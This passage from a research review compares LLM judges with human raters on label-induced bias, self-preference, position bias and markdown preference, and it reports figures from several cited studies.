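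However, the size of the effect is a reason for some caution. The gap of 0.82 points between the human and AI labels is about five times the gap for relationship advice and six times the gap for health answers. Perhaps the label influenced the human raters more because they saw the same one 32 times in a row. The models judged each comment separately, so repetition could not have strengthened the label's effect on them.

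### Why the three experiments disagree

| | Haverals and Martin | Sun and colleagues | Nahar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose the passage that fits a style better | Rate trust in a health answer | Rate the logic of a comment |
| Effect on people | 13.7 percentage points | 0.13 points out of 5 | 0.82 points out of 5 for flawed comments, none for sound ones |
| Effect on models | 34.3 percentage points | Same direction as people in all eight | No significant difference between labels |

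The choice of models explains very little of the difference in results, because the experiments used some of the same models. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gave higher trust scores to health answers with the human label, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was one of the 13 judges that favoured the human label in the Queneau experiment. Labels on the comments hardly affected these three models, so the tasks more likely explain the difference.

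**Choices and ratings.** A choice between two similar texts can turn a small preference into a large shift. Take the people who rated health answers. Their trust scores had a standard deviation of about 0.63, and the human label was worth 0.13. Suppose that they had instead compared two equally good answers with opposite labels, and picked whichever they would have rated higher. If the two ratings varied independently and followed a normal distribution, the share choosing the human-labelled answer would be

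Φ(0.13 / (0.63 × √2)) ≈ 56%.

Swapping the labels would then move one answer's share from 44% to 56%, a shift of about 12 points. The shift in the Queneau experiment was 13.7 points, so the two human results are close when put on the same scale.

Something similar may be true of models. Cheong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Transparency?*, had 1,970 people and two models rate a news article on a seven-point scale, with or without a line saying that AI tools had helped to create it. The line lowered GPT-4o-mini's ratings by 0.112 points and Qwen2.5-7B's by 0.133, and the effect on people was also below 0.15. In the Queneau experiment, GPT-4o-mini reacted to labels more strongly than people did. But those labels credited the AI with the whole text, so the format may not be the only reason the two studies differ.

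*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) shows more directly how small changes in ratings can affect decisions. The researchers changed only the AI-use statement in 150 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. When the statement said that an AI agent had run the experiments, Claude Sonnet 5.5 lowered its rating by 0.19 points on a ten-point scale. The researchers also simulated a conference that accepted the top-rated 27.4% of papers, with only one paper disclosing the agent. The disclosure caused 18% of the papers that would otherwise have been accepted to be rejected, not counting those that a second review would have rejected anyway.

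The answer format can't explain all the differences between the results, because the experiments on health answers and comments both used five-point ratings, but the labels affected the models' ratings in only one of them. If Nahar and colleagues had asked the models to choose between two comments of similar quality, a small preference might have appeared, but nobody has tried this.

**Style and logic.** A label might matter more for judgments of style, which has no right answer, than for judgments of logic, where a careful reader can find the errors. The models' results fit this explanation, but the people's results do not, since the label had a large effect on their judgments of logic.

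One of Queneau's exercises is a lipogram, a text that avoids a chosen letter, here "e". Wright's translation never breaks the rule, and GPT-4's version breaks it nine times. The models still chose GPT-4's version in 29% of cases with true labels and 64% with swapped ones, a shift about as large as their average across all styles. Among people, the number choosing GPT-4's version fell from 12 of 31 with true labels to 6 of 33 with swapped ones. With so few people, the 95% interval for that change runs from about −42 to +1 percentage points, so the fall may be chance, but there is no sign that people favoured the version labelled as human.

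However, a rule that is easy for people to check may be hard for a model, because models process text as tokens rather than letters and often fail at letter-level tasks. GPT-4o-mini even praised GPT-4's version for leaving out the "e". Perhaps raters rely on the label when they can't judge the text. That would explain the lipogram result but not the comment result, because people without a label were quite good at telling sound arguments from flawed ones. The human label seems to have kept raters from using this ability.

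Readers can reasonably consider who wrote a health answer when deciding whether to trust it, but the author has no bearing on whether an argument is valid. This difference could explain why the models reacted to labels on health answers and ignored them on comments. Data from the health experiment could help to test this explanation, because the trust score includes statements about whether the answer is clear and easy to read. If the human label raised those ratings as well, the models weren't just using relevant information. The Queneau experiment already counts against the explanation, since its judges only had to decide which text fitted the style.

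People may have the same bias as models but make noisier choices, as in the earlier example of two raters with equal biases. In that example's notation, the Queneau results give a b/σ of about 0.17 for people and 0.45 for models. The biases (b) would be equal if the noise (σ) were 2.6 times as large for people as for models.

The experiment can't settle this because it has no direct measure of human noise. The models judged each pair three times, but no person judged a pair twice. People may have had weaker preferences than the models. Without labels, they split evenly on the science-fiction exercise (15 of 30 chose GPT-4's version), while the models chose that version 30 times out of 38. Comparing all 30 exercises would show whether people's preferences were generally weaker.

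Noise can't explain why people's ratings of comments shifted much more than the models' did, because noise averages out in mean ratings. The models' narrower use of the scale doesn't explain their stability either. GPT-5.2 and Claude rated sound and flawed comments about half as far apart as people who saw no label did, so with the same bias as people, their ratings should still have shifted by nearly half a point.

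### Why models might favour human authors

Haverals and Martin suggest two sources for the models' bias. Training rewards models for matching human judgments, which may teach them to defer to anything human. The texts they learn from may also mention AI writing mostly to criticise it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because all the judges had been through both kinds of training.

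If carelessness causes people's bias, models probably don't share that cause. A person can skim a comment because its label is reassuring, but a model processes every token whatever the label says. A model can still give some tokens less weight, though the test with "[TAG]" showed that attention to the label poorly predicts the rating.

### Labels that say more about the author

The preference for human authors isn't universal among models. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write 4,800 short statements on social and political topics. The same models then rated how far they agreed with each statement, from 0 to 100%, under ten conditions. One condition had no label, and others credited "a person", an unnamed LLM, a person from a particular country, or one of the four models. (Labels that name the judge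 itself as the author also involve self-preference.)

Labelling a text as written by an LLM lowered agreement with it by 0.85 percentage points for Mistral, 0.53 for DeepSeek Reasoner and 0.34 for Grok 2, compared with no label. Labelling it as written by a person also lowered these models' agreement slightly, but by less overall. For OpenAI's o3-mini, both labels raised agreement, by 0.67 points for a person and 0.60 for an LLM.

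These effects are tiny, partly because the models' agreement ratings for most statements were already so high that they had little room to rise. Nationality mattered much more. Crediting "a person from China" lowered DeepSeek's agreement by 6.18 points overall, and by about 24 points on international politics. DeepSeek's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the author was labeled "a person", and 0% when the author was labeled as being from China. The reason given in its output was that the statement conflicted with the Chinese government's position.

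Germani and Spitale suggest that the models were judging whether the opinion suited the supposed author, rather than disliking Chinese authors as such. An American example supports this. Grok 2's agreement with a statement in favour of universal public healthcare was 95% when the statement was attributed to "a person", and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from the USA". The study had no human raters, so it can't show whether people would make the same mistake.

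In the news-article experiment, which included human raters, the models were more sensitive than people to the author's identity. Without the line about AI, GPT-4o-mini rated the article higher when a photograph and biography presented the author as Black rather than Asian, and Qwen rated it higher when they presented the author as a woman rather than a man. These differences largely disappeared when the line was present. Cheong and colleagues found that the line's effect on people did not depend significantly on the author's race or gender.

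Ratings also depend on how much of the work the label credits to the AI, at least for the newest models. Leysen and colleagues tested six AI reviewers, including Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Sonnet 5.5, with statements about AI use based on those in real papers. For three of the reviewers, the table shows how much each statement changed the rating compared with a statement that the authors had used no AI. The reviewers gave these ratings without first writing a review.

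| What the AI did | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polished the writing | −0.05 | −0.06 | +0.07 |
| Ran the experiments and drafted the text, with authors checking | −0.19 | −0.48 | −0.14 |
| Did all the work | −0.37 | −0.52 | −4.12 |

None of the six reviewers significantly penalised help with writing, and those that also saw statements about help with code or research didn't penalise that either. All six penalised a paper disclosed as fully AI-made. The effect in the middle row is significant for Sonnet and Argon but not for Flash. Writing a review first reduced Flash's penalty for a fully AI-made paper from 4.12 points to 0.51, but changed the other reviewers' penalties much less or not at all. Of the statements disclosing AI use, only the one about full automation didn't say that the authors took responsibility for the content, which may have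 lowered the ratings further.

Leysen and colleagues cite research in which readers marked down AI-generated writing more than AI-edited writing, though they did not test human reviewers themselves. The people who rated flawed comments made a similar distinction, treating the label "human with AI assistance" almost exactly like "human", and "AI with human assistance" much like "AI". When asked, they said the first label meant a person's ideas polished by AI, and the second meant an AI's ideas refined by a person.

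## Preference for one's own answers

A judge may also favour an answer because the judge wrote it. Researchers call this self-preference, and they usually test for it without telling the judge which answer is its own, as CoBBLEr did by using anonymous labels. The names "egocentric bias" and "self-enhancement" come from studies of people, who nearly always knew what was theirs.

### People and what belongs to them

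In 1979, the psychologists Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly asked husbands and wives to estimate separately their share of responsibility for household activities. The two estimates often added up to more than the whole. People overclaimed for unflattering activities too, such as causing arguments, so vanity was probably not the main reason. Ross and Sicoly suggested that people remember their own contributions more easily than their partner's. This explanation can't apply to a model that judges in a fresh prompt, because it has no record of having written anything.

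Even a slight link to oneself can affect judgment. *Psychologists uncover a new self-serving bias* (Jarrett, 2017) describes experiments by Aiden Gregg and colleagues in which participants imagined that either they or someone called Alex had a theory about a fictional planet. The theory was that one kind of creature there preyed on another. Participants then read seven facts, which mildly supported the theory at first and later counted strongly against it. They gave up the theory less readily when it was supposedly their own. They also favoured their own theory over one that belonged to nobody, which suggests they were boosting theirs rather than penalising Alex's. The effect was small, between 0.23 and 0.34 standard deviations according to *Introducing the SPOT effect* (Improbable Research, 2016).

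Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, tested people on arguments they had written themselves. They had 237 crowd workers solve five logic problems and give a reason for each answer. The workers then saw each problem again with another participant's answer and reason, and could change their own answer. For one problem, the researchers secretly swapped the labels, so that the worker's own answer and reason appeared as the other participant's and a different answer appeared as the worker's.

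Just under half of the workers did not notice the swap, and 56% of these rejected their own argument. They rejected 66% of their invalid arguments and 41% of their valid ones, so the false label made them more critical without making them reject everything. The share with a valid answer rose from 41% to 62%. In a second experiment, designed to check whether people simply do better on a second attempt, the rejection rate was similar, at 58%. However, the swap both presented the workers' own argument as someone else's and credited them with a different answer. Workers who rejected the "other" argument kept the answer credited to them, so loyalty to that answer may explain part of the result.

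None of these experiments tested whether people prefer their own text when they don't know it is theirs. The human equivalent would be a teacher marking unsigned essays, one of which the teacher wrote years ago and has forgotten.

### When a judge deserves to win

Raw self-preference can be very large. In *Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz (2026) had four models judge 8,000 unlabeled pairs of definitions, drawn from five English dictionaries and from the same four models. In the most extreme case, a judge preferred its own definitions by 73.3 percentage points. That figure appears not to be corrected for quality, so part of it could have come from a model writing unusually good definitions.

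To illustrate a correction, suppose a judge and a rival model answer the same 100 questions, and exactly one of them is right each time. The judge then compares the two answers to each question.

| | Questions | Judge picks its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's answer is right | 70 | 63 |
| Rival's answer is right | 30 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 75 |

The raw self-win rate is 75%, but 63 of the 75 wins are justified. Only 12 are not. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, write the difference between the wins a judge awards itself and the wins it deserves as

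bias = (1 − a)H − a(1 − L),

where a is the share of questions on which the judge's answer is better, L is how often it picks its own answer in those cases, and H is how often it picks its own answer in the others. Here that gives 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.05. The judge awarded itself 12 wins it hadn't earned and gave away seven that it had, so it came out only five ahead. Because the two kinds of mistake can cancel out, researchers who want to find favouritism look at H, which is 40% in this example.

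Even those 12 wins may not be favouritism, because the judge got these 30 questions wrong itself and may be bad at recognising the right answer to them, whoever wrote the wrong one. Researchers can check this by replacing the judge's wrong answers with another model's wrong answers to the same questions. If the judge picks the other model's wrong answers 10 times out of 30, only two of the 12 unjustified wins can be attributed to the judge having written the answer.

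### How much survives the correction

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) separated justified from unjustified wins for a judge's own answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models, from the small Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o. The tasks were 500 maths problems, 1,000 multiple-choice questions and a set of coding exercises, all with answers a program can check. The judges saw each pair in both orders and could declare a tie. The table gives percentages for five of the judges on the maths problems. The last two columns cover only pairs with exactly one right answer.

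| Judge | Picked its own answer (all pairs) | Own answer was right, when picked | Picked its own answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 76.1 | 29.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 26.5 | 81.2 | 63.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35.5 | 93.5 | 56.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.3 | 96.6 | 34.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 55.2 | 97.3 | 86.2 |

Judges that were better at a task picked their own answers more often (correlations of 0.77 to 0.82), and those answers were mostly correct. Qwen 2.5 72B picked its own answers the most, and 97% of those picks were correct. It was seldom wrong, but when it was wrong and the other model was right, it still picked its own answer 86% of the time.

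The 86% is uncertain, though. It is the unweighted average of the rates against the seven opponents. The rate was 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral Small, the two opponents that Qwen beat least often, and 100% against the other five. Those five would rarely have solved a problem that Qwen failed, so each 100% may be based on only a few problems. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment, they had only 20 maths problems for testing this judge's preference for its own wrong answers.

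Roytburg and colleagues then added the control from the example, replacing the judge's wrong or inferior answer with another model's. They applied it to reproductions of four earlier studies, with 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 pairs. They used the probability that the judge gave to each option instead of counting verdicts. The table shows that probability for the judge's own wrong answer, and how much higher it was than the probability for another model's wrong answer.

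| Judge | Maths: own wrong answer | Maths: excess | Factual questions: own wrong answer | Factual questions: excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.9% | −4.7 | 35.5% | +0.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 42.7% | +1.4 | 43.2% | +0.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.7% | +9.4 | 52.8% | +10.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.4% | −3.8 | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 54.1% | +20.0 | 62.0% | +19.3 |

On average, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. The amount remaining varied widely between judges. On maths, Qwen 2.5 72B kept more than a third of its self-preference, while Llama 3.1 8B kept none. Llama 3.3 70B showed none on maths but a great deal on factual questions. The larger models generally kept more, which is unfortunate because people are more likely to choose them as judges.

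The control may also remove too much. If some substitute answers came from models in the judge's own family, and the judge favours that family's style, the subtraction would hide part of a real preference. On tasks without a checkable answer, such as summarising news, other language models judged which text was inferior, and two inferior texts can differ greatly in quality. Roytburg and colleagues got consistent results with stricter ways of choosing the substitutes, including requiring the same wrong answer as the judge's.

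The control also weakens the evidence for one proposed remedy, which is to have judges reason before giving a verdict. Chen and colleagues found that judges who did this picked their own wrong answers less often. For Qwen 2.5 7B on maths, the rate fell from 57% to 19%. Roytburg and colleagues applied the control and found that reasoning reduced self-preference in some cases but increased it in others, notably for Qwen models and on factual questions. Reasoning probably helps a judge spot wrong answers in general, which lowers the raw rate without making the judge fairer to other models.

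### Recognising one's own text

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng proposed that models favour their own text because they recognise it. According to *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), they found that models could tell their own writing from that of people and other models without special training. When they fine-tuned models, recognition and self-preference rose together. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) calls recognition a plausible mechanism and warns that, when employers screen job applicants with a model, the bias favours those who wrote their résumés with the same model.

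The causation could also run the other way. A model asked which of several texts it wrote might just pick the one it likes best, so a model that strongly prefers its own writing would seem good at recognising it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Davidson and colleagues in which models asked to find their own answer among several picked whichever seemed best, regardless of who had written it.

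Models are also rather unreliable at recognising their own text. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), most did poorly at saying whether they had written a text. Some were highly accurate only because they nearly always answered no, which works well if most of the texts are by others. But *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) mentions a study in which the chat version of Llama 3 8B recognised its own text in several kinds of test, while the pretrained version did badly. The researchers could also make the model claim or deny having written a text by shifting its activations. This would be a good way to test the theory, because making a judge deny that it wrote its own answers should then reduce its preference for them.

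The preference disappeared under the control on the two collections of news articles that Panickssery and colleagues had used. GPT-4's probability of choosing an inferior summary was 18 to 23 points lower when the summary was its own than when it was another model's, and GPT-3.5's results were similar. Recognising its own summaries can hardly be why a judge favours them if it doesn't favour them on equal terms. However, this result covers only summaries that GPT-5 judged inferior.

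### Text that the judge finds predictable

A judge could favour its own writing without recognising it. Language models work by assigning a probability to each possible next token, and a model's own text tends to consist of tokens that it considers likely. Wataoka and colleagues suggested in 2024 that judges simply prefer text of this kind. The usual measure is the average log-probability per token,

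(1/T) Σ log p(token t | everything before it),

over the T tokens of the text. Values closer to zero mean that the text is more predictable to that judge.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested this idea on families of models. Each judge saw answers from its own family and from other families, but never its own answers. Judges from four families made 9,312 comparisons on 194 questions, with the answers shown in both orders. If a verdict reversed with the order, each side received half a win. The table shows the percentage of wins that each family's answers received.

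| Family of the answer | From its own family's judge | From the other three judges | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3 | 45.9 | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0 | 54.4 | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7 | 42.1 | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2 | 50.9 | 3.4 |

This comparison accounts for quality differently, by holding the answers constant and changing the judge. The Yi judge appears biased toward Yi's answers, because it gave them 49.7% of the wins while the other judges gave them only 42.1%. This bias isn't visible in its verdicts alone, since it gave the other families about as many wins. The other judges also liked Qwen's answers, so the Qwen judge seems less biased than it would if one looked only at its own verdicts. Without this correction, the bias scores correlated 0.95 with the quality of the answers. Checking how often the other three judges preferred the same model's definitions would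 also help to interpret the 73.3 points for dictionary definitions.

Judges could predict answers from their own model family much better than answers from other families. The average log-probability was −0.69 for their own family's answers and −1.38 for the others, so a typical token was about twice as probable (e^0.69 ≈ 2). When Awuni and colleagues added predictability to their statistical model, the effect of family fell by 61%. The effect didn't fall when they added blind human verdicts on 248 of the pairs, so quality as judged by people did not explain the preference. However, the two human raters agreed on only two thirds of the items they judged.

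Awuni and colleagues do not call predictability the cause of that 61%. Training teaches a model both what to write and what to value, so its own family's text may be predictable and seem good for the same reason. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, make a similar point about recognition. They compare the model to a person who imitates an admired author and then praises the imitation. The praise would show a taste for that style, but not necessarily a preference for oneself.

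### Being told "this is yours"

Recognition and predictability both depend on the text. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed the judge's writing from the test and then added labels. Ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, each chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences about events, characters, settings and style. Each model did this 30 times, and the same models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities. Nobody wrote a story, so the selections contained none of the models' own wording. The choices still differed enough between models that a simple classifier identified the right one of the ten about half the time.

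Without labels, seven of the ten judges scored their own selections higher than the other models' selections, by up to 1.09 points, and three scored them lower. Differences in quality again explained much of this. Kimi K2.6 favoured its own selections most, but nearly every other judge also ranked them among the best. After Chae and colleagues corrected for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same few scores, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

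Although self-preference averaged zero, some judges may have favoured their own selections while others marked them down. In a version of the analysis with all ten judges, self-preference varied considerably between them, with a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63 points depending on the quality.

For the labelled test, the researchers paired the judge's own selections with other models' selections that it had scored almost equally. They then showed the judge each selection separately, labelled as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model".

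| Who made the selection | Score when labelled as the judge's own | Score when labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed scores by more than 0.4 points, and the true author made no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own than to those labelled as another's. Compared with their scores without labels, six raised the score for "their own" selections and lowered it for the others. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro only raised the score for "their own", GPT-5.5 only lowered the score for the others, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered scores under both labels. A "(You)" tag had little effect on GPT-4 in the pairwise test by Sumita and colleagues, so either the newer models or the rating format may have made the label matter more.

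Part of the penalty may come from distrust of AI rather than self-preference. The label "another language model" also identifies the selector as an AI, and some judges trust a text less when it has an AI label. The experiment had no label such as "another person's selection", which would help separate the two reactions.

The effect was smaller and less uniform for full research proposals. Chae and colleagues had one outside model rewrite the proposals in a common style to reduce differences in wording. Labeling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by about 0.2 points out of 10, and also raised its scores for novelty and excitement. But it lowered the feasibility score by 0.12, which simple self-preference would not explain.

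Chae and colleagues argue that their blind test also counts against familiarity as an explanation, since each judge's own selections should have seemed the most familiar. That conclusion seems too strong. The sentences were ready-made and the researchers shuffled their order, so a judge's own selection was probably not much more predictable word for word than anyone else's. If predictable wording causes self-preference, self-preference should vanish when the wording is the same for everybody. The blind test shows that a shared taste in content is not enough to produce a general self-preference, but it does not settle whether wording has an effect.

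Lehr and colleagues found an even stronger effect of identity in a word-association task, though this task is very different from grading. They asked models to put one of two chatbots' names beside each word in a list of pleasant and unpleasant words. On OpenAI's website, GPT-4o matched its own name with the pleasant words and its rival's with the unpleasant ones 90 to 98% of the time. Through the developers' interface, where nothing in the prompt names the model, the figure was 51 to 53%, or about chance. Adding "You are ChatGPT" to the prompt restored the preference. When they told GPT-4o that it was Claude or Gemini, it preferred ChatGPT less than 1% of the time.

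Lehr and colleagues found the same result in most of the other models they tried and with an invented chatbot called Kingo, so the models can't just have been repeating the reputations of famous products. The prompt "You are not ChatGPT" did not produce the same preference, so mentioning the name was not enough to cause it. The models may still have been playing whatever character the prompt gave them. However, adding an instruction to be neutral and unbiased did not change Gemini's preference, which is some evidence against that explanation.

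### Which causes could work in people

The bias that models and people are most likely to share is a reaction to labels. Gregg's participants favoured a theory because an experimenter had told them to imagine it was theirs, which is much like telling a model that it made a selection. The effects may also be similar in size. The label had the most effect on ratings of how well the story ingredients depended on one another, where the models' scores rose by about 0.57 points. With a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, that is a rise of about 0.35 standard deviations, near the top of the range for people. However, the tasks have little else in common, and the effects in points were smaller for the other three qualities the models rated.

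The patterns differ in that people rated their own theory higher without rating Alex's lower, while most of the models did both. The causes may differ too. Trouche and colleagues think that people examine an argument less thoroughly when they agree with its conclusion, as they usually do with their own. A model doesn't skim, and presumably has no self-esteem to protect. It may have learned from human writing that people speak well of what is theirs, or from its chatbot training that it is a good assistant whose work should be good.

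People can recognise their own writing, but unlike a model judging in a fresh prompt, they can remember producing it. Once they had forgotten, they would have to rely on style and opinions, as the model does. Researchers could ask people to write answers and then, months later, to judge them unlabelled among other people's. Asking afterwards which answers they thought were their own would show whether any preference depended on recognition.

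Predictability is the cause most closely tied to how a language model works, since the model computes the probability of every token it reads. The looser equivalent in people is that they tend to trust statements that are familiar or easy to take in, and their own phrasing is probably both. But researchers can't directly measure the probability a person gives to each word, and how easy a text feels to read also depends on things like the typeface and the reader's tiredness. Awuni and colleagues suggest changing how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality the same. Researchers could show the same reworded answers to human raters, but they would have to measure reading time or ask how easy each version was to read, because wording that is predictable to Qwen may not be familiar to a person.

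## Answer order, length and formatting

People and LLM judges who compare two answers see their order, length and layout, even when nobody adds a cue. Only order is always irrelevant to quality. A longer answer may contain more information, and headings may make an answer easier to use, so a preference for either isn't necessarily a bias.

### The swap test

Researchers test for position bias by showing a judge the same two answers, A and B, in both orders. A position flip occurs when the judge prefers A in one order and B in the other.

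Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, show why one order is not enough. Let d be the judge's real preference for A, and b its preference for whichever answer comes first, both in log-odds. The log-odds of choosing A are then

d + b when A comes first, and d − b when A comes second.

If a judge sees the answers in only one order, we can't separate its preference for A (d) from its preference for first place (b), because we measure only their sum or their difference. With both orders, half the sum of the two log-odds gives d, and half the difference gives b. Suppose a judge picks A 80% of the time when A is first and 50% when it is second. The odds are 4:1 and 1:1, so the judge's odds for A would be 2:1 without the position effect, and putting A first doubles them.

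Most judges return a verdict rather than a probability, so researchers estimate the bias from many pairs. The flip rate counts every pair on which the verdict reversed when the answers were swapped, including reversals caused by noise. The net preference is the number of pairs on which the judge chose the first answer both times, minus the number on which it chose the last answer both times. This subtraction cancels out noise, as in the CoBBLEr results.

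A flip often means the judge can't tell which answer is better. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges agreed with JudgeBench's answer key on 60 to 69% of pairs that did not flip and 47 to 51% of pairs that did. On a flipped pair, one verdict is right and the other wrong, so accuracy over both orders is always 50%. Simple classifiers trained on a judge's activations in one order could predict flips, which may eventually make some second runs unnecessary.

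### How much position bias remains

Early judges often changed their verdict when the two answers were swapped. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), the largest of three PaLM 2 models preferred the same position in both orders on 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so on 56%. When the largest model did this, it chose the first answer 94% of the time. *Reliability without Validity* cites flip rates of 25 to 50% from other early work. Piaget and colleagues' test with dictionary definitions found a position preference of 65.7%.

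Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, concludes that position bias is now negligible. The study compared nine ways of reducing bias in five judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. The experiments ran between April and June 2025. To measure position bias, Soumik gave each judge 50 pairs of identical answers and allowed ties. The share of verdicts for the first answer minus the share for the second was at most 0.04 for every judge.

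That test is easy because a judge that notices the answers are identical will call a tie. Soumik also ran the judges on 400 real pairs from MT-Bench, once in a single order and once in both orders, with any disagreement between the two orders counted as a tie. The published counts allow a rough check for position bias. In the single-order run, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the first answer 214 times and the second 174 times. In the swap test, those counts fell to 180 and 166. If the first half of the swap test gave the same verdicts as the single-order run, 34 verdicts for the first answer did not hold after the swap, compared with 8 for the second. With no position bias, the two numbers should be about equal. All five judges leaned the same way, with a net preference for first place of roughly 2 to 7 percentage points, so the bias on ordinary pairs had become small but hadn't vanished.

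Other results from 2026 are less reassuring. *Reliability without Validity* tested 21 judges on MT-Bench in both orders and measured how far one position's share of wins was from 50%. The distance was 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, but 8.3 for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, that means a split of 62.5 to 37.5, or a net preference of 25 points. Soumik's counts imply a net preference of only 5 or 6 points for the same model on the same benchmark, so the prompt and the scoring must matter a great deal. The researchers also switched off reasoning in several of the newer models, which may have made them look worse than they are in normal use.

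The median flip rate also rose with difficulty, from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on the harder JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 7.7% to 25.3%, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, two of the strongest judges, flipped less often on JudgeBench.

A judge's order bias can even change direction between tasks. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, but when Zhang and colleagues had it compare summaries, it leaned moderately towards the second. Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned strongly towards the second summary, though on MT-Bench it was only 4.1 points from an even split. A low bias score on one task is therefore a poor reason to stop swapping the order of answers on another.

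Besides requiring a second run, swapping can lower a judge's measured agreement with people. When Soumik counted disagreements between the two orders as ties, agreement rose a little for all five judges on MT-Bench. It fell by between 1.5 and 11.1 points on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing. Soumik recommends against swapping on such sets. But a tie is always wrong on LLMBar, even though one of the two verdicts in each flipped pair is right. If ties scored half a point, counting flips as ties would leave a judge's average accuracy over the two orders unchanged. The loss therefore comes from the scoring rule, and swapping still identifies unreliable verdicts.

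### Order effects in people

People comparing two answers show little position bias. CoBBLEr's crowd workers preferred the first answer by a net 2 points. The annotators in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a dataset for training reward models, preferred the second response by 5.1 points. That may be a recency effect, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Distinguishing between these explanations would require showing the same pairs in both orders.

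The largest sample comes from Compar:IA, a French government site where people compare two anonymous chatbots. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes and found that the first-listed model won 49.94% of them. Chance alone would move that figure by about a quarter of a percentage point either way. However, the researchers describe the even split as consistent with the "balanced construction" of the published dataset. If that means someone shuffled the labels after the votes, the figure can't be used to tell whether voters favoured the model listed first.

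*PARIKSHA* (2024), a large multilingual evaluation, is the closest to a matched comparison. The researchers repeated 10% of the comparisons with the options flipped, for both the human raters and an LLM judge. Each gave the same verdict in both orders more than 90% of the time. When both answers contained invented facts, the judge still picked a winner in 87% of cases, and people did so in 53%. If a judge is reluctant to call a tie, the order of the answers could affect which one it picks when it has little else to separate them.

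Human raters show clearer order effects when they rate many items in a row. On the learning platform Canvas, work graded later received lower marks. But the psychologist Wändi Bruine de Bruin found in 2005 that later performers in the Eurovision Song Contest and figure skating tended to score higher. Such effects can't arise in a language-model judge that sees each pair in a fresh prompt.

Most language models process text from left to right, so a model comparing two answers can use the first when processing the second, but not the reverse. A person can reread the first answer after reading the second. This difference may partly explain why position affects models more than people in side-by-side comparisons, though none of these experiments tested it.

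### Markdown and plain prose

Soumik found a much larger bias in favour of markdown, the code that chatbots use for headings, bullet points and bold text. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 50 answers in two versions with the same content, one in markdown and one in plain prose. The judges saw each pair in both orders. The net preference for markdown was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama and 0.10 for GPT-4o.

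The preference for markdown depended on the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude always chose markdown for mathematics, but for creative writing Claude had no net preference between markdown and prose, and GPT-4o preferred prose. Some of this seems reasonable, since numbered steps help a reader follow a calculation and bullet points seldom improve a story.

To check whether people share the preference, Soumik and a volunteer each judged the same 30 pairs.

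| Rater | Chose the markdown version |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 53% |
| First annotator | 63% |
| Second annotator | 50% |

The two people chose markdown in 57% of their verdicts. Soumik concludes that the other four judges' preference is a bias that human readers don't share.

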